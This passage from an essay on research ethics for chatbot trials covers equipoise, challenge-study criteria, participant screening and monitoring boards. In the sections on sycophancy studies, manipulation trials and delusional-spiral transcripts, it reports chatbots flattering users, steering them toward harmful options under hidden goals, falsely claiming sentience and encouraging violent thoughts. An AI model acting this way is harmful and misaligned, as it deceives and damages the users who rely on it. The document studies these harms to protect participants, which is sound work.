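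London's distinction is more useful here because it depends on what participants could lose. Someone who gets one-sided advice about a minor quarrel risks a personal interest, so consent and a good scientific reason may be enough. If a trial recruits people with major depression, their basic interests are already under threat, and each arm has to meet the expert standard. Trials of emotional attachment are harder to classify. Growing fond of a chatbot over four weeks may be trivial, or it may weaken someone's capacity for other relationships, and researchers don't yet know which is more common.

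Equipoise is therefore most useful in chatbot trials where participants have a problem that experts know how to treat, and least useful when healthy adults try out a behavior that no expert would prescribe or forbid.

### The sycophancy experiments in *Science*

The experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026, are a good test case. The team first found that, across 11 leading models, chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States to test how this affects users.

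In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read a reply that either defended the poster or agreed with the forum. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed that a human or an AI had written it. In the third, the live-chat experiment mentioned earlier, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight turns.

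The table shows how much higher or lower the sycophantic group scored than the other group, on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, "human" or "AI" reply | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

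Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed source significantly changed these effects. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had read a non-sycophantic reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

This team was not in equipoise in Fried's sense, since the researchers had predicted that sycophancy would do harm. Clinical equipoise is harder to judge because it depends on the other arm. According to an earlier version of the paper, the team instructed the sycophantic chatbot in the live chats to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other chatbot to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable." The sycophantic chatbot approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial products did, so the condemning chatbot was the unusual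 one.

This complicates the live-chat result. In the imagined conflicts, participants who felt they were in the right were at least disagreeing with the forum's verdict. Nobody had judged the participants' own conflicts, and the team had deliberately chosen ambiguous types of dispute. The condemning chatbot was meant to find fault with everyone, including people who had done nothing wrong, so part of the one-point difference may come from blameless people feeling guilty. A counselor could reasonably think some of them would have been better off with the flattering chatbot.

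The experiment still seems ethically acceptable, mainly because little was at stake. The team used relatively minor conflicts to limit distress, participants consented, and Stanford's ethics committee approved the study. By London's standard, bad advice in one short conversation about an old disagreement affects only personal interests, so the team did not need to show equipoise.

### Compared with what?

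In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, the psychologist Ben Tappin objects to how people have interpreted these results. He accepts that the study was well designed to compare more and less sycophantic chatbots, but argues that it does not show that a sycophantic chatbot is worse than what people would otherwise do about a conflict, such as complain to a spouse or friend. Friends may well be more sycophantic than a chatbot instructed to condemn the user, and perhaps more so than the sycophantic one. The 49% figure has the same limitation, because the human replies came from internet strangers and advice columnists.

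Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral arm. They had found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval, so a neutral arm might have been a milder version of the sycophantic one. Ibrahim and colleagues' trial included both a neutral chatbot and a group with no chatbot.

Whether a chatbot looks helpful for loneliness can depend on what it is compared with. In one experiment that Tappin describes, people spent 15 minutes talking with GPT-3, talking with an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting alone with their thoughts. The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as the stranger did, while YouTube and sitting alone did not reduce it. Tappin has doubts about parts of the study's design and notes that it lacked an obvious comparison, time with friends or family.

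Comparing one flattering chatbot with three alternatives illustrates the effect on a trial. Suppose people who discuss a conflict with the flattering chatbot score 4.9 out of 7 on willingness to make amends. All the scores here are invented, although the first difference is close to the one in the live chats.

| Comparator | Comparator's score | Apparent effect of the flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|
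| A blunter chatbot | 5.4 | −0.5 |
| A friend | 4.7 | +0.2 |
| Nothing | 4.9 | 0 |

Y(1), the outcome with the flattering chatbot, is the same in every row. Only Y(0), the outcome without it, changes, and that alone makes the same chatbot look harmful, helpful or irrelevant.

Comparing a flattering chatbot with a blunter one measures the effect of a design choice. This is the right comparison for a company deciding how its product should behave, or for a regulator deciding whether to restrict flattery. Equipoise may hold if the blunter chatbot is merely frank, since experts could disagree about whether frankness helps people or drives them away. If it condemns everyone, experts might be unsure which of the two is worse, but many would probably prefer a third chatbot that asked how the other person saw things. London's test compares each arm with all the recognized options, including those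 outside the trial, so an investigator can't create equipoise by making the comparator as bad as the chatbot under test.

Comparing the chatbot with a friend measures what happens when a chatbot replaces a confidant, which is closer to what many people worry about. Equipoise seems plausible, because a friend may be just as partial as the chatbot but may also know both sides of the story. The trial would be difficult to run, because investigators can't control what the friend says and would have to exclude people who have nobody to call, who may be the ones most affected by chatbots. A finding of no difference would also be ambiguous. Miller and Brody make this point about drug trials without a placebo, where two treatments may perform equally well because both work or because neither does. If people are equally unwilling to apologize after talking with a friend or a chatbot, both may be harmless,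 or both may be encouraging them to hold a grudge.

Comparing the chatbot with **nothing** measures the effect of adding it to someone's life. For a healthy adult with a minor grievance, doing nothing is a good option, so few experts would object. For someone with major depression, experts know that effective treatments exist, so the comparison could fail the equipoise test because of the "nothing" arm, even if the chatbot turned out to be helpful. People assigned to "nothing" may also brood, watch videos or open another chatbot. Being on a waiting list, as the comparison group was in a trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot, may itself make symptoms worse.

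Equipoise therefore depends on all the options and the people choosing among them, so a committee cannot determine whether it holds by examining the suspect chatbot alone.

Investigators do not seem to choose comparators very consistently. In *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, Druart, Faria and colleagues (2026) say that trials of health chatbots often compare a highly engaging chatbot with something much duller, such as minimal educational material. Participants may then improve because they enjoyed the attention or expected to get better. The team has published a plan for a systematic review of these comparators, but had not begun screening studies when it submitted the plan.

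Tappin argues that studies of how chatbots affect society should compare using them with whatever people would have been doing otherwise. Researchers know little about what that is, and it may change as more people use chatbots, since a friend someone would have called may be talking to a chatbot too.

The same problem arises in law. The EU AI Act bans manipulative AI techniques that lead people to make a decision they "would not have otherwise taken" and that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Tappin found no definition of "otherwise" in the Act or its guidelines. A court could compare the chatbot with no chatbot, a less manipulative version or an ordinary advertisement, and its verdict might depend on which comparison it chose.

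### A chatbot built to be worse

Some research questions require a trial arm that nobody would recommend. For example, to learn how easily a chatbot can manipulate people into choosing the worse of two savings accounts, investigators might build one chatbot that gives honest advice and another that exploits each person's fears. No competent adviser would recommend the second, so the trial fails Freedman's first condition for the same reason that a trial of Laetrile does. Costello and colleagues' chatbots that argued for conspiracy theories are a real example, since it is hard to imagine an expert who thinks people are better off with invented evidence.

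The investigators may not know whether the manipulation will fail or work on nearly everyone, but this is uncertainty about how much harm the chatbot does. The plausible results range from no effect to a bad one, and the manipulative chatbot is unlikely to be better for participants. In Miller and Brody's terms, the trial has an honest null hypothesis and still gives some participants inferior treatment.

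Trials of warmth or flattery do not always fall into this category. Given the loneliness experiments, an investigator could honestly expect an affectionate chatbot to help some people while suspecting it would make others dependent. That defense weakens the more deliberately the team designs the chatbot to cause harm.

A trial with an arm built to be worse can't be justified by claiming that the arms might be equally good for participants. Miller and Brody would ask whether the knowledge is worth the risk and whether participants have freely accepted that risk. They use these criteria to defend studies that deliberately infect healthy volunteers, even though the infection is not a treatment.

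## Exposing people on purpose and the challenge study model

In a human challenge study, investigators deliberately infect healthy volunteers with a disease such as influenza or malaria, under controlled conditions, to learn how the disease develops or whether a vaccine works. Equipoise cannot justify such a study, because no expert thinks a healthy person is better off with malaria. If there is another justification, it might also apply to trials that give people a chatbot built to be worse for them.

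### Why doctors may infect volunteers

The volunteers usually get no health benefit. *The Future of Flu*, a review of influenza challenge studies, therefore argues that only the benefits to society can justify infecting them. The risks to the volunteers must still be reasonable, and investigators should not infect anyone if animal or laboratory experiments could answer the question. Evans (2020), in *Human Infection Challenge Studies*, is stricter about the benefits and requires some expectation, not just a possibility, that a successful study will lead to a widely available vaccine.

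Challenge studies have a good safety record. Since 1980, researchers have exposed well over 10,000 volunteers to dozens of pathogens without a reported death. They achieved this partly by avoiding pathogens likely to kill or permanently disable people, and by screening out volunteers at high risk of complications. WHO's 2016 guidance, *Human challenge trials for vaccine development*, covers only healthy adults who can give truly informed consent.

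Jamrozik and Selgelid (2020), in *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries*, reviewed the literature and interviewed 45 scientists and ethicists. They found wide agreement that challenge studies can be ethical even in poorer countries, provided the studies have a sound scientific rationale and the acceptance of local communities, and meet the usual requirements of research ethics.

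Challenge studies of COVID-19 were more divisive. *Back to WHAT?* objected that researchers knew too little about the virus's short-term effects and almost nothing about its long-term ones. Even a COVID-19 researcher could hardly volunteer with adequate knowledge of the risk, it argued. Some studies went ahead anyway, and according to PAHO's *Key criteria for the ethical acceptability of controlled human infection studies*, they provided data on infection and on the accuracy of diagnostic tests. The same objection applies to chatbot trials, because nobody yet knows the long-term effects of using an affectionate chatbot for a month.

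### Which criteria carry over

Sen and colleagues call research a "social challenge study" if it deliberately exposes people or communities to risks such as deception or loss of privacy in order to gain knowledge. Their examples include surveys that show people conspiracy theories and bots that researchers release on social media. They propose 12 criteria, mostly adapted from medicine, which fall into three groups:

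- **Whether the study is worth doing:** a scientific rationale, a lack of adequate alternatives, benefits that outweigh the harms, and consultation with the public.
- **Whether participants take part freely:** informed consent, limits on deception, fair payment and the right to withdraw.
- **Whether the investigators can limit the harm:** relevant expertise, low exposure, careful selection of participants and protection of third parties.

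The rule of minimizing exposure transfers well to chatbot trials. In an infection study, investigators use the smallest dose of the pathogen that will answer the research question. In a chatbot trial, they can limit how strongly the chatbot shows the behavior, how long each conversation lasts and how many conversations there are.

Sometimes a small change in study design is enough to avoid most of the harm. Sen and colleagues describe an experiment by Clifford and Sullivan, who found that answering survey questions about conspiracy theories raised belief in them by 3%. The effect mostly disappeared when respondents could choose between the conspiracy theory and another explanation. That solution works for researchers who want to measure beliefs without changing them, but it is less useful to those studying the change itself.

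Screening also carries over to AI trials, at least when participants know they are in a study, because investigators can ask about their health beforehand. The right to withdraw is in one way stronger than in medicine, because participants can end their exposure by closing the chatbot, while a volunteer who leaves a flu study still has the flu. But a chatbot, unlike the flu, may make people attached to it, and those it affects most may then be the least likely to leave.

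The containment used in infection challenge studies does not transfer well to chatbot trials. Volunteers in an infection study can stay in an isolation unit until they are no longer infectious. Investigators in a chatbot trial can limit access to their own chatbot, but they cannot limit what participants do after talking to it.

Third parties are harder to protect for the same reason. *Compensation for cures* notes that participants in infection studies can infect others without adequate supervision. Attachment to a chatbot doesn't spread like an infection, but a participant may repeat a false claim to a friend or reveal a relative's secrets to the chatbot. In the live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues, flattery made participants less willing to repair a real conflict with another person, who had not consented to the experiment.

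Finally, doctors who run challenge studies can treat many of the infections they cause, and can watch for complications in the meantime. There is no equivalent of an antimalarial drug for attachment to a chatbot. Investigators can correct a false belief in a debriefing, but it is not clear what they could say to make someone stop missing a chatbot.

### A dose dial for affection

Kirk and colleagues' trial of relationship-seeking AI, which ran between April and June 2025, is the closest thing this field has to a medical challenge study, because the team could control the dose. They call an AI relationship-seeking when it does things like express emotion, claim personal experiences, gradually share more about itself and show interest in the user.

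A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which it processes in many layers. The team trained another list of numbers, called a steering vector, that makes the model's replies warmer when added to the numbers at one of those layers and colder when subtracted. A multiplier, λ, sets how much of it to add:

*steered numbers = original numbers + λ × steering vector*

λ controls how warm the model is. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at +1 it gets the full increase in warmth, and at −1 it becomes cold and formal. The trial used λ values of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1.

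The team first tested the dial on 297 people, who perceived the chatbot as steadily more relationship-seeking as the setting rose but did not find it noticeably less coherent. The team had also tried settings of +1.5 and −1.5, but dropped them because the model did worse on standard tests. In simulated conversations, asking a steered model to be friendlier or more like a tool barely changed its style, while the same requests easily changed models that had only received written instructions. This matters for a dose study because participants who can change a chatbot's assigned behavior by asking no longer get the assigned dose.

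In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk with the chatbot for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had one session and answered more questions roughly a month later. The team also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or UK policy, and to use a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations.

The table compares people in the four-week trial who had a relationship-seeking chatbot (+0.5 or +1) with those who had a relationship-avoiding one (−0.5 or −1). The first five outcomes are on scales from 0 to 100, and the last two are in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary between people.

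| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 |
| Social health | +0.04 (not significant) |

The warm chatbots' advantage in how engaging people found them fell from 11 points at the start to four by the 20th session, while sadness at parting rose. Attachment peaked at +0.5 and was lower at +1, perhaps because the chatbot seemed overfamiliar at that level.

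The team also looked for individuals who came to like the chatbot less while feeling sadder about parting from it, which they considered a sign of dependency. About 23% of participants fit this pattern. To express the effect of the warm settings, the team used the number needed to harm, which is how many people must receive an exposure for one more person to be affected:

*number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with the exposure − risk without it)*

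About one additional person showed the pattern for every 23 given a warm, relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a cold, relationship-avoiding one, a difference in risk of about four percentage points. Roughly 800 people received one of the two warm settings, so about 35 more of them probably showed the pattern than if they had all received a cold one. The difference was larger between people who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot and those who discussed politics with a cold one, at one additional person for every 11.

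These figures describe trends in questionnaire answers over four weeks, and none of these people received a diagnosis. Still, the team exposed people to a suspected harm, and it seems to have affected some of them, as one would expect in a challenge study.

### How the trial meets the criteria

The trial does well on scientific rationale and lack of alternatives. A single session had no detectable effect on people's intention to seek AI companionship a month later, but four weeks of sessions did have an effect. A shorter trial would have put participants at less risk but missed this effect.

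The use of several doses also seems justified. With a pathogen, investigators can usually assume that a larger dose is at least as dangerous as a smaller one. Here the middle dose produced the most attachment, so testing only the two extremes would have underestimated the effect. The coldest setting, −1, was not a harmless placebo either. At the end of the study, participants could say goodbye to the chatbot, and 15.8% of those who did so at −1 felt more negative toward it afterward, compared with 2.0–3.5% at the other settings.

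The UK AI Security Institute, a government organization, approved the research through an internal review process, and a departmental ethics committee at the University of Oxford also approved it. Each institution was reviewing a trial that its own researchers helped run, which is normal for a university committee. All participants gave informed consent.

During every conversation, participants could press a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers, but they used it only for technical problems. This is reassuring about sudden distress but provides little evidence about attachment, since someone growing fond of a chatbot has no obvious reason to report it. The team also provided educational resources in weekly debriefs. When the study ended, they explained its purpose and offered resources on relationships with AI in an "off-boarding" process. About 93% of participants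 agreed that they had enjoyed taking part.

Two parts of the study design may also have discouraged participants from withdrawing. The team paid £12 an hour plus bonuses for completing weeks of the study, which is common in long studies but rewards people for staying. Each week, participants also discussed with the chatbot whether they were willing to continue. This was one of several tasks that tested the chatbot's influence, and the team planned to report those results separately. If the chatbot encouraged people to stay, the task would have interfered with their right to withdraw, which is supposed to protect them from the chatbot.

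The team kept the daily sessions short, but the effects were only partly contained, because participants with the warm chatbots finished the study more interested in seeking AI companionship elsewhere. The last measurements in the four-week group came from the final session, so they can't show whether that interest faded. Sen and colleagues therefore recommend following participants for longer, and complain that few studies do.

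### Would people have met the behavior anyway?

One possible defense of such trials is that commercial chatbots already behave this way, so participants face no risk that they wouldn't face at home. Data from Kirk and colleagues can be used to test this claim. They had GPT-4.1 score how relationship-seeking 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 were, then matched those scores to their dial. The median model released in 2025 was at 0.28 on that dial (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.39).

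Two of the five arms were therefore above the typical product. The +0.5 setting was nearly twice the median and the +1 setting was more than three times it. Newer models tended to be warmer, so some participants may already have been using a chatbot at +0.5. But the median counts every model equally, regardless of how many people use it, so it does not measure the dose the average person was getting.

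The defense also has to account for how often people encountered the behavior. The trial asked people to talk to a chatbot every weekday, but only 4% of participants had been using AI daily for companionship or emotional support. These conversations came on top of whatever AI people used at home, so most participants in the warm arms were probably exposed to more relationship-seeking behavior than they would have been otherwise.

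The defense is also in tension with the purpose of the trial. If everyone were going to get the same exposure anyway, assigning people to it would make no difference, and the trial would find nothing. But the assignment clearly had an effect, because the warm chatbots increased people's interest in AI companionship in general compared with the cold ones, though part of that gap may have come from the cold chatbots putting people off.

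Medical researchers face a similar argument in places where a disease is common. Sen and colleagues note that joining a challenge study there may add little to a volunteer's existing risk, while the absolute risk remains high. Even if a volunteer would probably have caught malaria anyway, investigators who infect that person owe them treatment.

The comparison with commercial products is better evidence that the trial was worth doing. Attachment peaked at a setting not far above that of typical products, which were becoming warmer. The results therefore have the kind of social value a challenge study needs, because they bear on decisions companies were already making for many millions of people.

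### Whom to leave out

Researchers usually make challenge studies safer by admitting only people who are unlikely to be seriously harmed. In medicine, that often means healthy adults between 18 and 30. Sen and colleagues ask what a "healthy" participant would be online but do not answer the question.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition or was undergoing treatment, as a precaution. They then randomly assigned 233 people to one of three chatbots based on GPT-4o. The first gave neutral advice, the second had a hidden goal of steering people toward a harmful option, and the third had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics.

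Participants imagined being a fictional user. In the financial scenarios, the user wanted a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication or a website for buying clothes. In the emotional scenarios, the user was dealing with low self-esteem, a conflict with a friend or criticism at work. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that might not exist or a habit of blaming oneself. Participants rated the options before and after talking with the chatbot for at least 10 turns.

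In the emotional scenarios, about 42% of participants shifted toward a harmful option with either manipulative chatbot, compared with 13% with the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, about 60% did so with the manipulative chatbots. The paper reports the neutral chatbot's rate in those scenarios as 28% in the results and 36% in the abstract, but the gap is large either way. Giving one of the manipulative chatbots a list of tactics added little to the effect. Most participants found the manipulative chatbots helpful.

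Nobody lost money or followed bad advice about a real friend, and everyone learned the best answers afterward. These protections seem proportionate for a trial in which two of the three chatbots worked against the participants. But people may be less careful with an invented person's budget than with their own, so the trial is stronger evidence that chatbots can change stated preferences than that they can make people act against their interests.

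The exclusions may have biased the results in the other direction, causing the trial to underestimate the danger to the public. Even in this screened group, people with lower self-esteem were somewhat more likely to make harmful financial choices, and the people the team excluded may have been more susceptible still.

A simple calculation shows how large such an error could be. The average risk of harm in a population is:

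*average risk = (share who are vulnerable × their risk) + (share who are not × their risk)*

Suppose 5% of users are vulnerable and have a 20% risk of harm from a chatbot, while everyone else has a 1% risk. The average risk is then 1.95%. A trial that excludes vulnerable people would estimate the risk at 1% and miss about half of the people harmed. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever harm is concentrated in a small group.

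A trial that admitted everyone would still include few vulnerable people. With 1,000 participants, there would be only about 50, perhaps 25 in each of two arms, which is too few for a precise estimate. To get one, investigators would have to seek out many more vulnerable people, which means deliberately exposing those they have most reason to protect.

Kirk and colleagues recruited a sample that matched the UK population in age, gender and race. They describe excluding only people who failed checks of attention or engagement. They acknowledge that reports of mental health crises suggest more serious harm is possible in vulnerable users than they found in the general population.

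Screening can also miss vulnerable people. Sen and colleagues point out that vulnerability depends on circumstances and is not a fixed trait of certain groups. Someone who is well when a four-week trial begins may lose a job or stop sleeping in the second week. People who need the money may also hide a diagnosis to take part.

Investigators could ease the dilemma by proceeding in stages, starting with healthy adults and short conversations, then admitting people with mild symptoms under clinical supervision if the first results are reassuring. They could also reverse the exposure by recruiting people who already spend hours a day with an affectionate chatbot and giving a random half of them a less affectionate version. That would test the same behavior in the people most exposed to it without increasing anyone's exposure, although losing a familiar companion might be distressing.

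### What simulated patients and donated transcripts can replace

Before exposing vulnerable people to potentially harmful AI behavior, investigators should check whether they can learn enough another way. Sen and colleagues observe that social researchers nearly always have some alternative, so the useful test is whether that alternative would provide equally valid and realistic knowledge. The main alternatives to exposing people at risk of psychosis or suicide are simulated patients and transcripts from people who have already been harmed.

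In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users with depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment. Each simulated user also had an aim, such as getting reassurance or permission to do something risky. The five conditions and six aims made 30 profiles, and the team ran each profile three times against each of nine models from 2024 and 2025, producing 810 conversations. Another model then scored the chatbots' replies for risk.

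Chatbots behaved most worryingly with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and less so with simulated users who had no mental health problem. Their behavior tended to get worse as conversations went on. This supports the worry about excluding ill people from trials, since a chatbot that seems safe with healthy people may behave differently with someone who is ill.

The study's published *Peer Review File* contains some strong objections. One reviewer found the conclusions unpersuasive without human validation, so the team asked 27 clinicians to rate a sample of the exchanges. The clinicians considered only 1% of the sample clearly artificial. Their ratings of the chatbots' behavior agreed slightly more with the automated scores than with one another, though neither agreement was strong. Another reviewer noted that the conversations stopped after at most 10 turns, while some users in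 recent tragedies had exchanged thousands of messages. That reviewer also objected that the first version had not shown that the chatbot and the user were making each other worse.

A simulation can show that a chatbot endorses a delusion. But even a perfectly realistic one can't measure the outcome that matters most, whether a person becomes more or less ill, because no real person takes part. The simulated users also had instructions to provoke failures, so the results don't show how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

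Donated transcripts come from real people, including people a trial would exclude. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a study from the SPIRALS project, analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm. Some users came through a survey and others through a support organization. The team developed 28 labels for what users and chatbots did, such as expressing a delusion or claiming to be sentient, and used a language model to apply them.

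More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. One user died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. No ethics committee would approve a trial designed to produce such conversations.

As with other donated transcripts, researchers cannot tell from these what caused the harm, and the team left out any that showed no evidence of delusions. Conversations tended to continue much longer after messages expressing romantic interest, but Moore and colleagues say such topics could either promote heavy use or result from it.

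Both methods can still make a trial safer. Investigators can use simulated patients to screen out the worst versions of a chatbot, and transcripts to decide what to watch for during the trial, such as a chatbot that begins to claim it is sentient or a user who begins to talk about love.

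## Data safety monitoring boards and stopping rules

Someone has to watch a running trial for signs that it is harming participants. In medicine, this is often the job of a data safety monitoring board (DSMB), a group independent of the investigators that reviews each arm's interim results and can recommend stopping the trial.

### What a board can see

Many of the harms that might occur in a chatbot trial also occur without chatbots. Among 1,000 adults, some will become depressed, lose a partner or have a panic attack within a month. If 34 people in a trial get markedly worse, the board needs to know how many were in each arm to judge whether the chatbot contributed.

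An ethics committee generally sees a trial's results only for all participants together, according to FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), guidance for organizations that run trials of drugs and medical devices. The data safety monitoring board is often the only oversight group that sees both safety and effectiveness results for each arm. An independent statistician usually prepares these figures for the board.

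Investigators who review these figures themselves may not judge them objectively, because they designed the trial. Knowing the results early can also change how they run it. For example, they may try harder to keep people in one arm. An advisory group to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) proposed outside monitoring committees in 1967, partly because of such concerns.

FDA still listed its 2024 guidance as a draft in July 2026, so the 2006 version continues to apply, though neither version is binding.

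### Who serves on a board and what it can do

The most detailed recent rules are in an NIH institute's policy, *The National Institute of Nursing Research Policy for Data and Safety Monitoring* (2026), which requires a board to have at least five voting members. Together, the members must have expertise in clinical trials, statistics, research ethics, the condition or population under study, and the work of monitoring boards.

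The FDA recommends that board members have no ongoing financial relationship with the trial's commercial sponsor or its direct competitors, apart from payment for serving. People with strong known views about the treatment are usually unsuitable too. For a chatbot trial, these criteria would exclude many of the most knowledgeable people, because they work for AI companies or have taken a public position on whether companion chatbots are dangerous. The FDA acknowledges this problem in medicine and warns against defining independence too rigidly.

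The board works under a written charter, which sets out when it will meet, what data it will see and what it may recommend. Meetings often have an open session, where investigators can discuss matters such as recruitment and dropouts, and a closed session about the results by arm. Most often, the board recommends that the trial continue unchanged. It can also recommend:

- pausing enrollment until the board has resolved a concern;
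- excluding a group that seems to be at higher risk;
- reducing the dose or dropping one arm;
- telling participants about a new risk, and in some cases asking for their consent again;
- stopping the trial.

In a trial like the one by Kirk and colleagues, which gave people chatbots with five levels of warmth, a board could recommend dropping the arm with the warmest chatbot while the other arms continue.

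The board only makes recommendations. Under the FDA's guidance, the sponsor makes the final decision, so a company that sponsored a trial of its own chatbot could overrule the board. NINR gives the board more influence by requiring a lead investigator who disagrees with the board to reach an acceptable decision with the local ethics committee.

### Which trials need a board

FDA regulations require a board only for certain emergency research without consent, but the agency strongly recommends one when participants are at risk of death or serious illness. NIH (1998) requires one for any multi-site trial it funds that poses potential risk to participants. NINR also requires one for Phase III trials, the large studies that typically compare a new treatment with the standard one. NINR lets a lead investigator monitor a trial alone only if the trial has a single site, poses minimal risk and includes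 no vulnerable populations.

The National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) sorts the studies it funds into three levels of risk. A board set up by the institute must monitor studies at the highest level, which covers those that could cause serious or lasting harm and those with "significant uncertainty about the nature or likelihood of adverse events." Read literally, the second criterion covers almost any month-long trial of an affectionate chatbot. The institute may have had more dangerous uncertainties in mind, since most of its examples are new drugs, implants and similar products, or treatments for serious conditions.

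NIH has also reduced the number of studies that count as clinical trials. For grant applications due on or after May 25, 2026, NIH's *Implementation of Changes for Basic Experimental Studies with Humans* (2026) removes the default requirement for data and safety monitoring from experiments that do not aim to advance health directly. These experiments still need ethics review where the Common Rule requires it. An experiment on how flattery affects judgment could easily qualify as basic research, while a trial of whether a chatbot relieves depression would not. A trial of whether an affectionate chatbot makes people lonelier could go either way, depending on how the investigators describe its purpose.

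### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

A board that looks at the data often can stop a harmful trial sooner, but it is also more likely to stop a harmless one. To see why, it helps to know how statisticians usually measure the strength of evidence for a difference between two arms:

*z = difference between the arms ÷ standard error of the difference*

The standard error is roughly how much the difference would vary by chance if investigators repeated the trial many times. If the two arms are really the same, z will be above 1.96 or below −1.96 in only 5% of trials. Researchers often treat such a result as statistically significant.

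The 5% chance of a false alarm applies to a single look at the data. Each further look increases the chance of seeing a large difference by luck. Lecture notes from the University of Washington (2023) give the probability of at least one false alarm as 8.3% with two equally spaced looks, 12.6% with four and 19.3% with ten. With unlimited looks, a false alarm is certain. The probability for four looks is lower than the 18.5% for four independent tests because each look includes the data from earlier ones.

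A stopping rule deals with this by requiring a larger z. Two common rules have the names of the statisticians who proposed them. Pocock's rule uses the same threshold at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's starts with a very high threshold and lowers it as data accumulate. SAS's *The SEQDESIGN Procedure*, a manual for statistical software, gives the thresholds for four equally spaced looks:

| Look | Pocock: threshold for z | False-alarm risk so far | O'Brien–Fleming: threshold for z | False-alarm risk so far |
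|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.36 | 1.8% | 4.05 | 0.005% |
| 2 | 2.36 | 3.2% | 2.86 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 2.36 | 4.2% | 2.34 | 2.1% |
| 4 | 2.36 | 5.0% | 2.02 | 5.0% |

Both rules keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5%, but they distribute it differently across the looks. Pocock's rule is more likely to stop a trial early. If the true effect is as large as the investigators planned for, Pocock's rule stops the trial by the second look 58% of the time, compared with 29% for O'Brien and Fleming's. But a trial that runs to the end under Pocock's rule needs about 18% more participants than one with a single final analysis, while O'Brien and Fleming's needs only about 2% more.

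### An example with 2,000 people

Suppose 2,000 people start a trial on the same day. Half get a flattering chatbot and half get a neutral one, and a board reviews the results at the end of each week for four weeks. The board counts the people whose depression scores have worsened by at least a threshold the investigators set in advance. After two weeks, 24 people in the flattering arm and 10 in the neutral arm have reached that threshold.

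The rates are 2.4% and 1.0%, a difference of 1.4 percentage points. To calculate the standard error, the statistician assumes that both arms have the same underlying rate, which is 1.7% when the arms are combined:

*standard error = √(0.017 × 0.983 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.0058*

*z = 0.014 ÷ 0.0058 ≈ 2.4*

This is above Pocock's threshold of 2.36 but below O'Brien and Fleming's threshold of 2.86 for the second look. A board would therefore have grounds to recommend stopping under Pocock's rule, but would probably let the trial continue under O'Brien and Fleming's.

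A small change in the data or the formula would reverse the result under Pocock's rule. With 23 deteriorations in the flattering arm instead of 24, z would be 2.28 and the trial would continue. It would also continue with 24 if the statistician used a common correction for small counts, which lowers z to 2.25. The investigators should therefore specify both the formula and the threshold in advance, or the choice of formula could decide the outcome.

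Waiting can also harm participants. If people in both arms keep deteriorating at the current rate, the counts after three weeks will be 36 and 15, giving a z of about 3.0, which is above both thresholds. O'Brien and Fleming's rule would therefore delay the decision by a week, during which the flattering chatbot would cause about seven more people to deteriorate. That may be acceptable in exchange for stronger evidence if the outcome is a worse questionnaire score, but not if it is a suicide attempt.

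### Should harm require less proof than benefit?

The FDA says it is usually appropriate to demand less proof of harm than of benefit before stopping a trial. If a board stops a trial because a drug seems to work, the evidence has to be strong enough to persuade doctors to use it. SAS warns that an early result under Pocock's rule may not persuade them. If a drug seems harmful, waiting for better evidence puts participants at risk. A board can therefore use a lower threshold for harm, such as Pocock's, and a higher one for benefit.

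This reasoning is less straightforward when the purpose of a trial is to find out whether something is harmful. Suppose the board stops the trial in the example after two weeks. The chatbot's maker could reasonably object that the result barely crossed the stopping threshold and that early estimates are unstable. If regulators and other researchers agreed, the trial would have exposed participants to a harmful chatbot without settling the question, and someone might have to repeat it on other people. A low threshold for stopping protects participants but may leave future users with weaker evidence.

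The best compromise is probably to set the stopping threshold according to the severity of the harm. A board might recommend stopping on fairly weak evidence of an increase in psychiatric emergencies. It would make little sense to stop because people were becoming slightly more attached to a chatbot if the investigators wanted to measure attachment and participants had agreed to that risk.

A lower threshold for harm should also apply to both arms when both receive a chatbot. In a comparison of warm and cold chatbots like Kirk and colleagues', either arm could be worse, whereas the board of a placebo-controlled drug trial usually knows which arm to worry about.

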